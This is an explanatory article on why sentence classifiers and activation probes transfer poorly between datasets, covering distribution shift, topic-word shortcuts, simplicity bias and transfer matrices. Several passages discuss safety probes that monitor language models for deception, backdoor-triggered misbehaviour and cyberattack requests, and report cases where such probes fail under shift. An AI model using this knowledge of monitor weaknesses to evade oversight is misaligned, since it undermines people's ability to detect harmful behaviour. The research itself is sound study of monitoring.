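# How Sentence Classifiers Transfer Between Datasets, and What Their Score Rankings Reveal

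## Scores, thresholds and differences between datasets

A sentence classifier is a program that sorts sentences by whether they have some property, such as being spam, asking for help with a crime, or making an argument. The property its builders want to find is the *target property*. They train the classifier on a *source dataset*, a collection of sentences that people have labelled positive (has the property) or negative (lacks it). They usually intend to use it on a *new dataset*, such as posts from another website or from the following year. Transfer is how well the classifier works on the new dataset.

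Sentence classifiers often transfer badly between datasets. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) tested this in argument mining, the branch of language processing that looks for arguments in text. For *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, they trained four language models on each of 17 English datasets and tested them on all the others. The best model averaged 0.79 on test sentences from the same dataset, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Of the tests on a different dataset, 97% scored below that average, and 8% scored below 0.5, roughly what guessing would give.

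The running example is an invented classifier of the same kind, built to find sentences that make an argument. Its builders collected the source dataset from a debate site during a dispute over nuclear power, so three quarters of the arguments in it concern nuclear power, compared with one in ten of the other sentences. Words such as "reactor" are therefore more common in arguments than in other sentences in this dataset, though mentioning a reactor does not make a sentence an argument. A feature that is correlated with the target property in this way, without being part of it, is a *surface feature*. The surface feature here is *topical vocabulary*, the words that show what a sentence is about.

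### From a sentence to a decision

The simplest text classifiers ignore word order. To score a sentence such as "We should keep the reactors open, because they emit no carbon," they count how often each word occurs, multiply each count by a weight learned for that word in training, and add up the products and a constant. The sum is the *score*, and a higher score means the sentence is more likely to have the target property. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) presents keyword counting as a model of the same form.

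Suppose training has produced these weights: 0.6 for "should", 0.9 for "because", 1.8 for "reactors", 0.7 for "carbon", 1.0 for "plant", 0.5 for "cooling", zero for the other words below, and an offset of −2.0. The sentence about keeping the reactors open then scores 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.8 + 0.7 − 2.0 = 2.0. Three more sentences go through the same sum:

| Sentence | Argument? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We should keep the reactors open, because they emit no carbon. | yes | 2.0 |
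| The plant has two reactors and a cooling tower. | no | 1.3 |
| Schools should require uniforms, because they hide differences in income. | yes | −0.5 |
| The school introduced its uniform in 2015. | no | −2.0 |

To turn scores into decisions, the builders need a *threshold*, the score above which they treat a sentence as positive. Logistic regression, the most common way to train a classifier like this one, converts a score *s* into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a score of 0 corresponds to 50% and is the usual default threshold. At that threshold, the classifier gets the first and last sentences right and the middle two wrong.

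Builders can move a classifier's threshold without retraining it. The best threshold depends on which kind of error is worse, and a system can use two thresholds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that needs little compute to decide the cases with very high or very low scores, and sent the rest, about 8% of the total, to a large language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

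Moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores. The usual measure of that order is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive sentence scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. The table contains four pairs of a positive and a negative sentence. The positive sentence scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Within each topic alone, it would be 1.

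### Classifiers that read activations

A classifier can also take a language model's activations as input. These are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence. A simple classifier, usually linear, that uses them is called an *activation probe*. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes for harmful requests. He picked a layer, averaged its activations over the last eight tokens of each request, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. For one of his models, Llama-3.1-8B, that meant 4,096 numbers per request. The probe's score is *w · x + b*, which means multiplying each activation by its weight, summing the results and adding an offset. The arithmetic is the same as for word counts. A person can look down a list of word weights and notice that "reactors"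 has the largest, but the probe's 4,096 weights aren't labelled with words.

People train probes for two main reasons. One is that activations may carry information that the model's answers leave out. Tsatsos cites earlier probes that test whether a statement is true, whether a response is deceptive, and whether a model with a planted backdoor is about to misbehave. The other is cost. A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples, and the language model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues note that having a second, comparably capable language model check every interaction could double the cost. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

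Probes, which read a model's internal activations, also have trouble transferring between datasets. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers when the training and test data came from the same distribution, but this separation largely disappeared when the training data came from a different task. Probes trained and tested within each distribution still did well, which indicates that the activations contained information about correctness in every case but were related to it differently in each distribution.

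### Counting the errors

Suppose the builders set aside 100 sentences from the source dataset before training, 40 of them arguments, and now run the classifier on them with its threshold at 0. Each sentence lands in one of four cells:

| | Classified as argument | Classified as non-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Argument (40) | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Non-argument (60) | 6 false positives | 54 true negatives |

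*Precision* is the share of sentences classified as positive that really are positive, 30 of 36, or 83%. *Recall* is the share of positive sentences that the classifier finds, 30 of 40, or 75%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of negative sentences that it wrongly classifies as positive, 6 of 60, or 10%. Raising the threshold never increases recall or the false-positive rate. It usually increases precision, but not always. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds.

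F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.79 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so flagging everything cannot produce a good F1. The figures from Feger and colleagues are *macro* F1, the average of the F1 with arguments as the positive class and the F1 with non-arguments as the positive class. For the table above, macro F1 is 0.83.

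Accuracy, the share of all sentences classified correctly, is 84% here, but it is a poor measure of performance when one class is rare. O'Connor's lecture *Classification Evaluation* (2024) uses an example from a textbook in which 100 of a million tweets are about a company's pies. A program that labeled every tweet "not about pies" would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of those 100 tweets.

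### Three kinds of distribution shift

All these numbers describe sentences from the source dataset. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the source dataset and a new one in the sentences, the labels, or how the labels relate to the sentences. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts the main kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed. In its notation, X is the input, here a sentence, and Y is its label.

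In *covariate shift*, the distribution of sentences, P(X), changes, while the chance that a given sentence is positive, P(Y|X), does not. For example, the new dataset might come from a forum about schools, where people argue over uniforms and homework. An annotator would label any one sentence the same way in either dataset. The shift would not harm a classifier that had learned exactly what an argument is, but a trained classifier only approximates that rule, and the approximation can be bad for kinds of sentence that were scarce in training. The argument for uniforms in the first table scores −0.5 because nothing in it gets the weight that "reactors" gets.

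*Label shift* is a change in *prevalence*, the share of sentences that are positive. P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) stays fixed because the sentences within each class look the same as before. (González and colleagues call it prior probability shift and list seven other names for it.) Suppose the builders run their classifier on the debate site's full archive, where the same kinds of sentence occur but only 10% are arguments instead of 40%. Recall and the false-positive rate are each computed within one class, so they stay at 75% and 10%. Out of 1,000 sentences, the classifier now finds 75 of the 100 arguments and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 others. Precision drops from 83% to 45%, although the classifier has not changed.

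Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, give a medical example. They trained a model to detect malignant lung nodules on 357 malignant and 322 benign ones, and it classified about 75% of each kind correctly. If only one nodule in a hundred were malignant, the model would still flag almost one person in four for further examination. At these rates, about 3% of the people flagged would have a malignant nodule.

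Label shift also makes the classifier's probabilities wrong. If a score of 0 correctly meant a 50% chance that a sentence was an argument at a prevalence of 40%, it means about a 14% chance at a prevalence of 10%, because the odds of any sentence being an argument have fallen sixfold. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains how to correct the probabilities with Bayes' theorem once the new prevalence is known. For a logistic regression, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score, so the ranking of the sentences doesn't change.

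*Concept shift* is a change in what the label means, so the same sentence gets a different label and P(Y|X) changes. For example, "Nuclear power is dangerous" makes a claim without giving a reason. It is positive under a guideline that counts any claim as an argument, but negative under one that requires a reason. Most of the datasets that Feger and colleagues used define arguments by their claims, but one requires evidence or reasoning on a topic, and another bases its labels on the presence of five markers such as "so", "if" and "but". Adapting to concept shift requires new labels, and González and colleagues describe it as the hardest of the three shifts because the change lies outside anything the classifier learned from.

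These are idealised cases, and two real datasets will usually differ in several ways at once. In the collection that Feger and colleagues assembled, any two datasets share 7% to 36% of their combined vocabulary, and prevalence ranges from under 2% in a set of Wikipedia sentences to 83% in a set from debate sites. A classifier with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10% on both sets would have a precision of about 12% on the Wikipedia set and 97% on the debate set.

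### Why held-out sentences do not reveal a shift

The builders in the example tested their classifier on a random held-out set of sentences it had never seen. This is standard practice, and it detects a classifier that has merely memorised its training sentences. But both parts of a random split come from the same collection, so they have the same mix of topics and the same prevalence, apart from chance differences. The same annotators also labelled both parts by the same guideline. A larger held-out set only measures performance on the source dataset more precisely.

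Three quarters of the arguments in the source dataset concern nuclear power, as do one in ten of the other sentences. Among the 100 held-out sentences, that makes 30 of the 40 arguments and 6 of the 60 others. A rule that flagged every sentence about nuclear power and no others would produce the same four counts as the classifier, and the same F1 of 0.79. These counts alone are therefore not enough to distinguish that rule from a classifier that had learned something about arguments and made ordinary mistakes.

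The split would be enough if future sentences came from the same distribution as the source dataset. Machine learning normally assumes they will, but Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* that this assumption often fails for text, because people keep finding new things to talk about.

### Ranking, threshold, prevalence or labels

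A test on a new dataset can show that performance has fallen but cannot by itself show why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Among the four sentences scored earlier, the argument for uniforms scores −0.5 and the plain statement about uniforms scores −2.0. If the new dataset comes from a forum that discusses only schools, a classifier with its threshold at 0 accepts neither sentence, and recall is zero. The argument still ranks above the plain statement, so moving the threshold to −1 separates them correctly. If the dataset also contains descriptions of power stations, moving the threshold is not enough. The sentence about the cooling tower scores 1.3, well above the argument for uniforms, so the ranking itself is wrong and no threshold can accept the argument and reject the description.

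If precision falls but recall does not, the reason may be only that positives are rarer in the new dataset, as they are in the debate site's archive. If the new dataset's annotators followed a different guideline, the classifier may make errors even though it correctly applies the definition it learned in training.

A classifier can do worse on new data because of its ranking, its threshold, the prevalence or the labels. Prevalence cannot explain the drop behind the 97% figure from Feger and colleagues, who drew 850 arguments and 850 non-arguments from each of their 17 datasets. Their results don't separate the other three causes, because macro F1 mixes ranking errors with threshold errors and the definition of an argument varied between datasets.

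## How a classifier comes to rely on topic words

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its predictions match the labels in the source dataset as closely as possible. If the arguments in that dataset mostly concern nuclear power, a large weight on "reactors" improves the match, and training does not penalise that weight for being unrelated to arguing.

### The log-odds of a topic word

For naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, anyone can work out the weights by hand. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a sentence is positive divided by the probability that it is negative, so log-odds of 0 mean 50%. The classifier starts from the log-odds implied by the prevalence, and for each word *w* in the sentence it adds

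ln( P(*w* | positive) / P(*w* | negative) )

The method is naive because it treats words as independent of each other within each class.

Take a source dataset in which half the sentences are positive. A topic word occurs in 95% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, so its presence adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. A weak cue to the target property, perhaps "because", occurs in 65% of the positives and 35% of the negatives, and adds ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. In the version of naive Bayes that also counts missing words, the absence of either word subtracts the same amount, because the percentages are symmetrical. That gives four kinds of sentence:

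| Topic word | Cue | Log-odds | Probability of being positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 3.6 | 97% |
| present | absent | 2.3 | 91% |
| absent | present | −2.3 | 9% |
| absent | absent | −3.6 | 3% |

With the threshold at 0, the topic word decides every case. Outweighing it would take five cues of this strength. On the source dataset, this gives an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.96.

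Suppose that in a new dataset the topic word occurs in half the positives and half the negatives, while the cue is as informative as before. The correct weight for the topic word is now ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, but the classifier still adds 2.94. Its accuracy falls to 50% and its AUROC to 0.575, whereas the cue alone would have given 65% and 0.65. No change of threshold raises the classifier's accuracy above 57.5%.

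Logistic regression instead usually starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly adjusts each one according to the errors on the sentences that contain the word. At the first step, every sentence has a predicted probability of 50%, so the change in a word's weight is proportional to the difference between the share of positives and the share of negatives that contain it. That difference is 0.90 for the topic word and 0.30 for the cue, so the topic weight initially grows three times as fast. Once the topic weight has grown, most predictions are nearly right, and the small errors that remain raise the cue's weight more slowly. With enough data and steps, logistic regression arrives at the same four log-odds as in the table.

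### Topic words in argument classifiers

Researchers in argument mining knew about this risk, and many tested their classifiers on topics left out of the training data. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, checked whether classifiers that did well on such tests still relied on topic words. Their classifiers were based on BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained them on seven controversial topics and tested them on an eighth, repeating this until each topic had been left out once. To see which words affected the predictions, they used LIME, a tool that varies the words in a sentence and fits a small linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

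Of the 20 most heavily weighted words for each topic, 62.5% were topic words. For gun control, the 20 words included "criminals", "background" and "checks", but none that typically introduce an argument, such as "if" or "because". Argument words were the largest group only for cloning, the topic on which the classifiers scored best. LIME only approximates what a classifier does, and the researchers sorted the words by hand, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern. The researchers think some topic words carried over to the left-out topics because the eight topics are closely related.

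Errors in an earlier system partly fit this account. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) describes a manual check of sentences the system misclassified. Of 100 false positives, 58 were on topic but mostly gave background information or an opinion without evidence. Among the false negatives, 61 did not mention the topic explicitly. But the other 42 false positives were off topic, so topic words cannot explain all the errors. When the researchers added training sentences from the target topic, recall rose and precision fell. They took this as a sign that the models had begun to emphasise topic over features that work for any topic.

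### How datasets acquire the correlation

Arguments are rare in most text, so dataset builders often search for them. One dataset used by Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues consists of Wikipedia sentences found with query patterns, and 70% of them are positive. A search returns only the positives that match the query. If the builders then take their negatives from somewhere else, the query words alone separate the two classes.

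A labelling rule can have the same effect. Feger and colleagues obtained their highest score, 0.96, on the dataset whose labels depend on five markers such as "so" and "but". Classifiers trained on it scored at most 0.63 on any other dataset. The markers are related to arguing, but they are a small part of it.

Positive and negative examples may also come from different sources. In *What Have Been Learned & What Should Be Learned?*, Guo, Han and Huang (2021) trained a classifier to sort Chinese documents into politics, sport, education and computing. It was 98.92% accurate on the test set, but it classified the word "team" as sport, and inserting "team" into a sentence about education changed the prediction to sport. It also classified a stock phrase beginning "based on" as sport. Many of the sport documents were academic reports on Chinese sports, full of terms like "abstract" and "significant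 difference". In a dataset like this, a classifier can score well partly by recognising where a document came from.

The topic words a classifier relies on can also depend on when the data was collected. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues mention a sentiment classifier that treated "Shrek" as a positive word because the film was popular at the time.

In natural language inference, a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers wrote many of the sentences in the standard datasets, and their habits affect which words they use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that a classifier can often guess the label from words in the second sentence, such as "no" and "sleeping", without seeing the first. For example, a worker who has to contradict a sentence about people doing something can just write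 that they are sleeping.

Templates make the correlation even stronger. Lovering and colleagues deliberately used them to generate datasets in which, for instance, every grammatical sentence began with one of a few words such as "often". Dataset builders create the same kind of correlation by accident when they generate one class from a template and collect the other from real text.

The problem also affects models that aren't classifiers. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) on financial advice from a right-leaning group of Reddit posts. The model's answers on unrelated political topics became more right-leaning.

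### Why pretrained networks do not escape

A word-count classifier cannot represent much beyond vocabulary. A pretrained network can, but it may still rely on a shortcut instead of the target property. Lovering and colleagues start from a case in which a BERT model fine-tuned for natural language inference predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment". But the other 10% were evidence against the shortcut, and other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so the classifier failed to use information that was available to it.

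Lovering and colleagues proposed that the outcome depends on how easily the network can extract each feature and how many training examples contradict the surface feature. To measure ease of extraction, they counted the bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who already has the network's representations. The count is low when a classifier learns to detect the feature quickly and accurately.

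The first test of this idea used lists of ten numbers. The surface feature was the presence of a 2, and every positive list contained one. In one version, a list was positive if it also contained a 1, which is as easy to detect as a 2. The network learned the correct rule when only 0.1% of the training lists were counterexamples, meaning negative lists that contained a 2. In another version, a list was positive if its first and last numbers were equal. This feature is much harder to detect, and the network failed to learn the rule even when a large share of the lists were counterexamples.

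Next, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 generated datasets that each paired a rule of grammar with a surface feature. For each dataset they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. The easier the rule was to extract compared with the surface feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract, models used it even without counterexamples. The sentences were artificial, and the researchers say they have not shown that ease of extraction is the cause. Still, the result suggests that classifiers will tend to rely on topic words, because the presence of "reactor" is much easier to detect than whether one clause gives a reason for another.

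Researchers call the general tendency *simplicity bias*. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) summarises a 2020 experiment in which image networks could use either of two equally predictive features. The networks usually relied on the one that a linear classifier could more easily read from them before training. Sometimes they relied on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was linear.

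More recent work looks at when this happens. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a linear model receives two numbers. One always has the same sign as the label and has size β_c. The other has size β_s and matches the sign of the label with probability α. The analysis predicts that the unreliable feature dominates when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

and in experiments with gradient descent, the standard training method, the model's behaviour changed at this boundary. If the unreliable feature is right 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% larger than the perfect one.

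Training time can also affect which features a classifier relies on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks learning to classify coloured digits. The networks learned colour almost immediately, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. Noise in the data could keep colour dominant.

Simplicity bias does not always favour topic, and it is not always harmful. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports an earlier finding that GPT-3 tended to interpret numbers in a prompt as indicating sentiment rather than topic. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of the bias in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and found that the best strength depended on the task.

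A model can also learn misleading correlations during pretraining. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) distinguishes these from the ones learned in fine-tuning, so a balanced fine-tuning dataset may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on them.

### Equal scores from different classifiers

If several rules fit the source dataset equally well, a classifier's test score on that dataset cannot show which rule it has learned. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification* in 2020. McCoy, Min and Linzen had already observed it in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019). Their copies of BERT differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning and did about equally well on the usual test set, but they did very differently on sentences that broke the word-overlap shortcut.

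Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that a classifier can have a perfect AUROC and still rely on a surface feature. Let T be 1 if a sentence has the target property and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if it has the surface feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose one classifier's score is T and another's is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. The second classifier scores every positive at least 1 and every negative at most α, so both classifiers have an AUROC of 1. But only the second classifier's score changes when the surface feature changes and the target property does not.

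Klein then measured how much this happens in activation probes on two language models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. In one setting, the probes had to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, and gender matched the stereotype in 90% of the training examples. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 65 of 70 probes had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best one. When Klein changed only the person's gender in the biographies, the scores from these 65 probes shifted by an average of 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses, depending on the probe. In restaurant reviews, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, again among probes with equivalent AUROCs.

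Classifiers with a higher AUROC did not reliably depend less on the surface feature. The rank correlation between AUROC and this dependence ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings.

The experiments suggest that probes come to rely on a feature because it correlates with the label in the training data. In ordinary product reviews, 66% of negative reviews and 68% of positive ones contain a self-reference, whereas 64% of negative reviews and only 30% of positive ones contain a negation. Klein selected training reviews so that each feature in turn agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the probes came to depend on self-reference at least as much as on negation. When Klein removed the correlation from the training data, most of the systematic dependence disappeared, though some remained for the restaurant reviews. A language model wrote the edits to the biographies and product reviews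 and was also one of the two models that checked them, so some edits probably changed more than they should have.

Two other papers report similar failures. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept but aren't necessary for it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared probes that detect whether a language model's answer matches what the model takes to be true. Most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on one test, but some of the same probes ranked answers worse than chance on datasets that separated truth from properties that often accompany it, such as compliance.

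### Native-language identification on Reddit

The most detailed study of topic words is *Topics to Avoid* (Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, 2019). It examines native-language identification, a task in which classifiers are especially likely to rely on such words. The classifier reads English text and has to determine the writer's first language from how they write. The study used Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. A neural network trained on about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe was 52.5% accurate on 32,000 other posts from those forums and 25.7% accurate on 32,000 posts from unrelated forums.

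To find out what the network had learned, the researchers listed the words most strongly associated with each language in the training data. The Swedish list began with "sweden", "swedish" and "swedes", the French list included "sarkozy" and "macron", and the Greek list included "syriza", a political party. Almost none of the words reflected how a person's first language affects their English. The researchers then masked the top 20 words for each language in the test posts, without retraining the network. Accuracy on the Europe forums fell by almost 20 percentage points, to 32.8%.

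Kumar and colleagues next tried to train a network that ignored topic. They gave each word a log-odds score for each language, converted the scores to probabilities, and multiplied these across the words in a post, as naive Bayes does. They thus represented each post as a mixture of ten topics, one per language, with most of the weight on the Swedish topic if the post was full of words like "stockholm".

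The new network has three parts. An encoder turns a post into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts the author's language from those numbers, and an adversary predicts the mixture of topics from the same numbers. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the encoder stays fixed while the adversary learns to predict the topics. In the second, the adversary stays fixed while the encoder changes so that the classifier still predicts the language correctly but the adversary gives every topic the same probability.

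At first, the adversary's predictions were uniform after each round, as intended, but with a little more training it could predict the topics again, because the encoder had kept the information in a different form. Kumar and colleagues solved this by training a new adversary in every round, keeping the old ones, and picking one at random at each step.

| | Europe forums | Other forums |
|---|---|---|
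| Ordinary network | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Ordinary network, top 20 words masked | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| Adversarial network | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial network, top 20 words masked | 38.7% | 21.6% |

Masking lowered the adversarial network's score on the Europe forums by about 10 points, half the drop for the ordinary network. The adversarial network attended most to words such as "the", "in" and "to", and non-native speakers find articles and prepositions hard. A second method of finding important words still turned up "greece", "romania" and "france", so the network still depended partly on topic.

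On the other forums, however, the adversarial network was less accurate than the ordinary one. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that it beat other methods of removing topic, which is true but leaves out the more important comparison with the ordinary network. The adversarial network did better on essays by applicants to American universities. It scored 60.4% on essay questions that the researchers had left out of training, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary network, and lost almost no accuracy on familiar questions.

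The difference probably comes from how the topics were chosen. The applicants answered set questions, so an essay's subject is a weak clue to where its author comes from. Reddit users write about what they like, and Swedes presumably mention Sweden on other forums too. Masking the geographical words in posts from those other forums lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 25.7% to 21.0%, so the words had been useful even outside the forums it was trained on.

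### When topic is legitimate evidence

Using topic is therefore not always an error. If a correlation holds where the builders will use the classifier, ignoring it wastes information. In the log-odds example, on data like the source dataset, the classifier is right 95% of the time with the topic word and 65% of the time with the cue alone.

The classifier can still do well if the correlation is weaker in the new dataset. Suppose the topic word occurs in 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives there. Its correct weight is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 rather than 2.94, so the classifier's probabilities are too extreme, but its accuracy is still 80%. Using the cue alone is more accurate only when the topic word agrees with the label less than 65% of the time. If they agree less than 50% of the time, the classifier does worse than guessing.

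Removing a surface feature can also increase error even when the feature adds no information because the other features completely determine the answer. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) analyses this effect in linear models. When there are too few training examples to determine all the weights, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the extra feature changes which set training selects.

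Whether a word will stay correlated with a label is an empirical question that the word's meaning does not settle. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues call a word's relation to a label spurious if nobody would expect the word to determine the label. By that definition, the relation is spurious for "Shrek" but not for "fantastic", and "Hollywood" is somewhere in between. But "Shrek" was useful for predicting the label for as long as people were writing favourable reviews of the film.

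Even a correlation that holds across datasets can be the wrong thing for a classifier to use if people read its score as a measurement of the target property. In the biographies that Klein used, 85% of the surgeons were men and 91% of the nurses were women. Gender would help a classifier guess the occupation in any collection with similar proportions, but using it would also lower the surgeon score of a woman whose biography describes her work as a surgeon.

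## Measuring transfer from one dataset to another

To find out whether a correlation, such as the one between "reactors" and arguing, holds outside the source dataset, builders have to test the classifier on sentences from another dataset. The result depends on the training and test datasets and on what the labels mean in each.

### Transfer matrices and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Researchers measure transfer in two main ways. For a transfer matrix, they train one classifier on each dataset and test every classifier on every dataset. With 17 datasets this gives 289 results. The training and test sentences come from the same dataset in the 17 results on the diagonal, and from different datasets in the other 272. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, researchers train on all the datasets except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset, so 17 datasets give 17 results.

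A matrix of scores shows which source datasets work for which test sets. It is safest to compare classifiers on a single test set, since the sentences and labels stay the same. A test set is probably unusual if every classifier trained on other datasets does badly on it. If only one classifier does badly, but does so on every test set from outside its source dataset, it has probably learned something specific to that source.

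The matrix doesn't show why some datasets transfer better than others. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned a language model to detect hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. Transfer was better between similar languages (rank correlation 0.46) and between datasets from the same years (0.35). But the datasets also differed in their topics, platforms and annotators, and the researchers could only partly control for these differences.

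Training and testing on the same dataset does not always give the highest score. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the model trained on Persian. The Persian training set had about 1,000 hateful posts, while the Arabic and Indonesian sets had about 4,500 each.

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is closer to what builders do, because they usually train on all the data they have. It also reduces the influence of surface features that work in only one dataset. If the word "reactors" is associated with arguments in only one of 16 training datasets, training on the other 15 will usually reduce its weight. A surface feature that works in most of the 16 keeps its weight, and if it also works in the left-out dataset, its contribution to the score counts as successful transfer.

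Training on more datasets can also make a classifier worse. When Bokaei and colleagues trained on all 14 languages together, including Persian, F1 on Persian was 16 points lower than with a single training language. Training on Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian raised it by 3 points. The researchers chose these four languages using the transfer matrix, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

### A bound on the error on new data

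Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on a new dataset. Let ε_S(h) be the error rate of a classifier *h* on the source dataset S, and ε_T(h) its error rate on the new dataset T. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the datasets grow, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

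The first term is the error on the source dataset, which the builders can estimate with held-out sentences.

The second term measures how distinguishable the two sets of sentences are, ignoring their labels. Any two classifiers of the type the builders are using will disagree with each other on some share of the source sentences and some share of the new ones. The term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of such classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 1. Researchers can estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. If the best such classifier mistakes a share *a* of the source sentences for new ones and a share *b* of the new sentences for source ones, the estimate is 1 − *a* − *b*. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 1 if it is always right.

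The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on S and T for the classifier that does best on the two datasets together.

The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h\**. On the new dataset, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the new dataset than on the source dataset. On the source dataset, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

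The earlier example with a topic word and a cue shows how large each term can be. Suppose the classifiers are linear and their only inputs are whether each word is present. The classifier that uses only the topic word has a source error of 5%. Both words are present or both absent in 63.5% of source sentences and 50% of new ones. No pair of classifiers gives a larger difference, so the second term is 13.5%. The classifier with the lowest combined error on the two datasets also uses only the topic word. It is wrong on 5% of source sentences and 50% of new ones, so λ is 55%. The bound is therefore 73.5%, while the classifier's actual error on the new dataset is 50%.

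Most of the bound in this example comes from λ because no rule based on those two words works well for both datasets, even though the labels mean the same thing in both. A classifier that could also follow a sentence's reasoning might have a λ close to zero.

If the labels mean different things in the two datasets, better features may not help. Suppose both datasets contain the same sentences, but the annotators followed different guidelines and gave different labels to 30% of them. Any label a classifier gives one of these sentences is wrong in at least one dataset. Its error rates on the two datasets therefore add up to at least 30%, so λ is also at least 30%.

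Real datasets seldom share sentences, so a powerful classifier could recognise which dataset a sentence came from and apply that dataset's guideline. This would make λ small, but classifiers that can tell the datasets apart also make d(S, T) large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) therefore holds that a useful bound needs one term for the difference between inputs and another for the difference between labelling rules.

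Labelling rules differ a lot between argument mining datasets, although Ben-David and colleagues expected such differences to be small in practice. Estimating λ requires labels from the new dataset. The bound is only an upper limit on error, so a large value doesn't mean that transfer will fail.

### Transfer between 17 argument datasets

Feger and colleagues made a transfer matrix for each of four language models. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are closely related. The fourth, WRAP, had extra pretraining intended to help it recognise arguments on any topic. Each training set had 1,020 sentences. When only the best model's score was kept for each pair of datasets, the diagonal averaged 0.79 and 62% of the transfer scores were below 0.65.

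Over all 289 pairs, WRAP averaged 0.61 and the other three averaged between 0.56 and 0.58. Some of WRAP's lead may come from its extra pretraining, which used a distinction between inference and information. One of the 17 datasets, a set of tweets, bases its labels on the same distinction, and WRAP averaged 0.75 on it after training on other datasets, far above its usual transfer score.

A few transfers worked well. BERT scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on scientific papers about sustainable development. Training on a dataset that defines arguments by evidence or reasoning gave scores above 0.75 on two datasets that define them by claims, so a difference in definition does not always prevent transfer.

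The researchers then trained each model on 16 datasets together and tested it on the seventeenth. The averages rose to between 0.63 and 0.66. They attribute the improvement to the variety of the training data, but the joint training sets were also 16 times larger, and the experiment does not separate the effects of variety and size.

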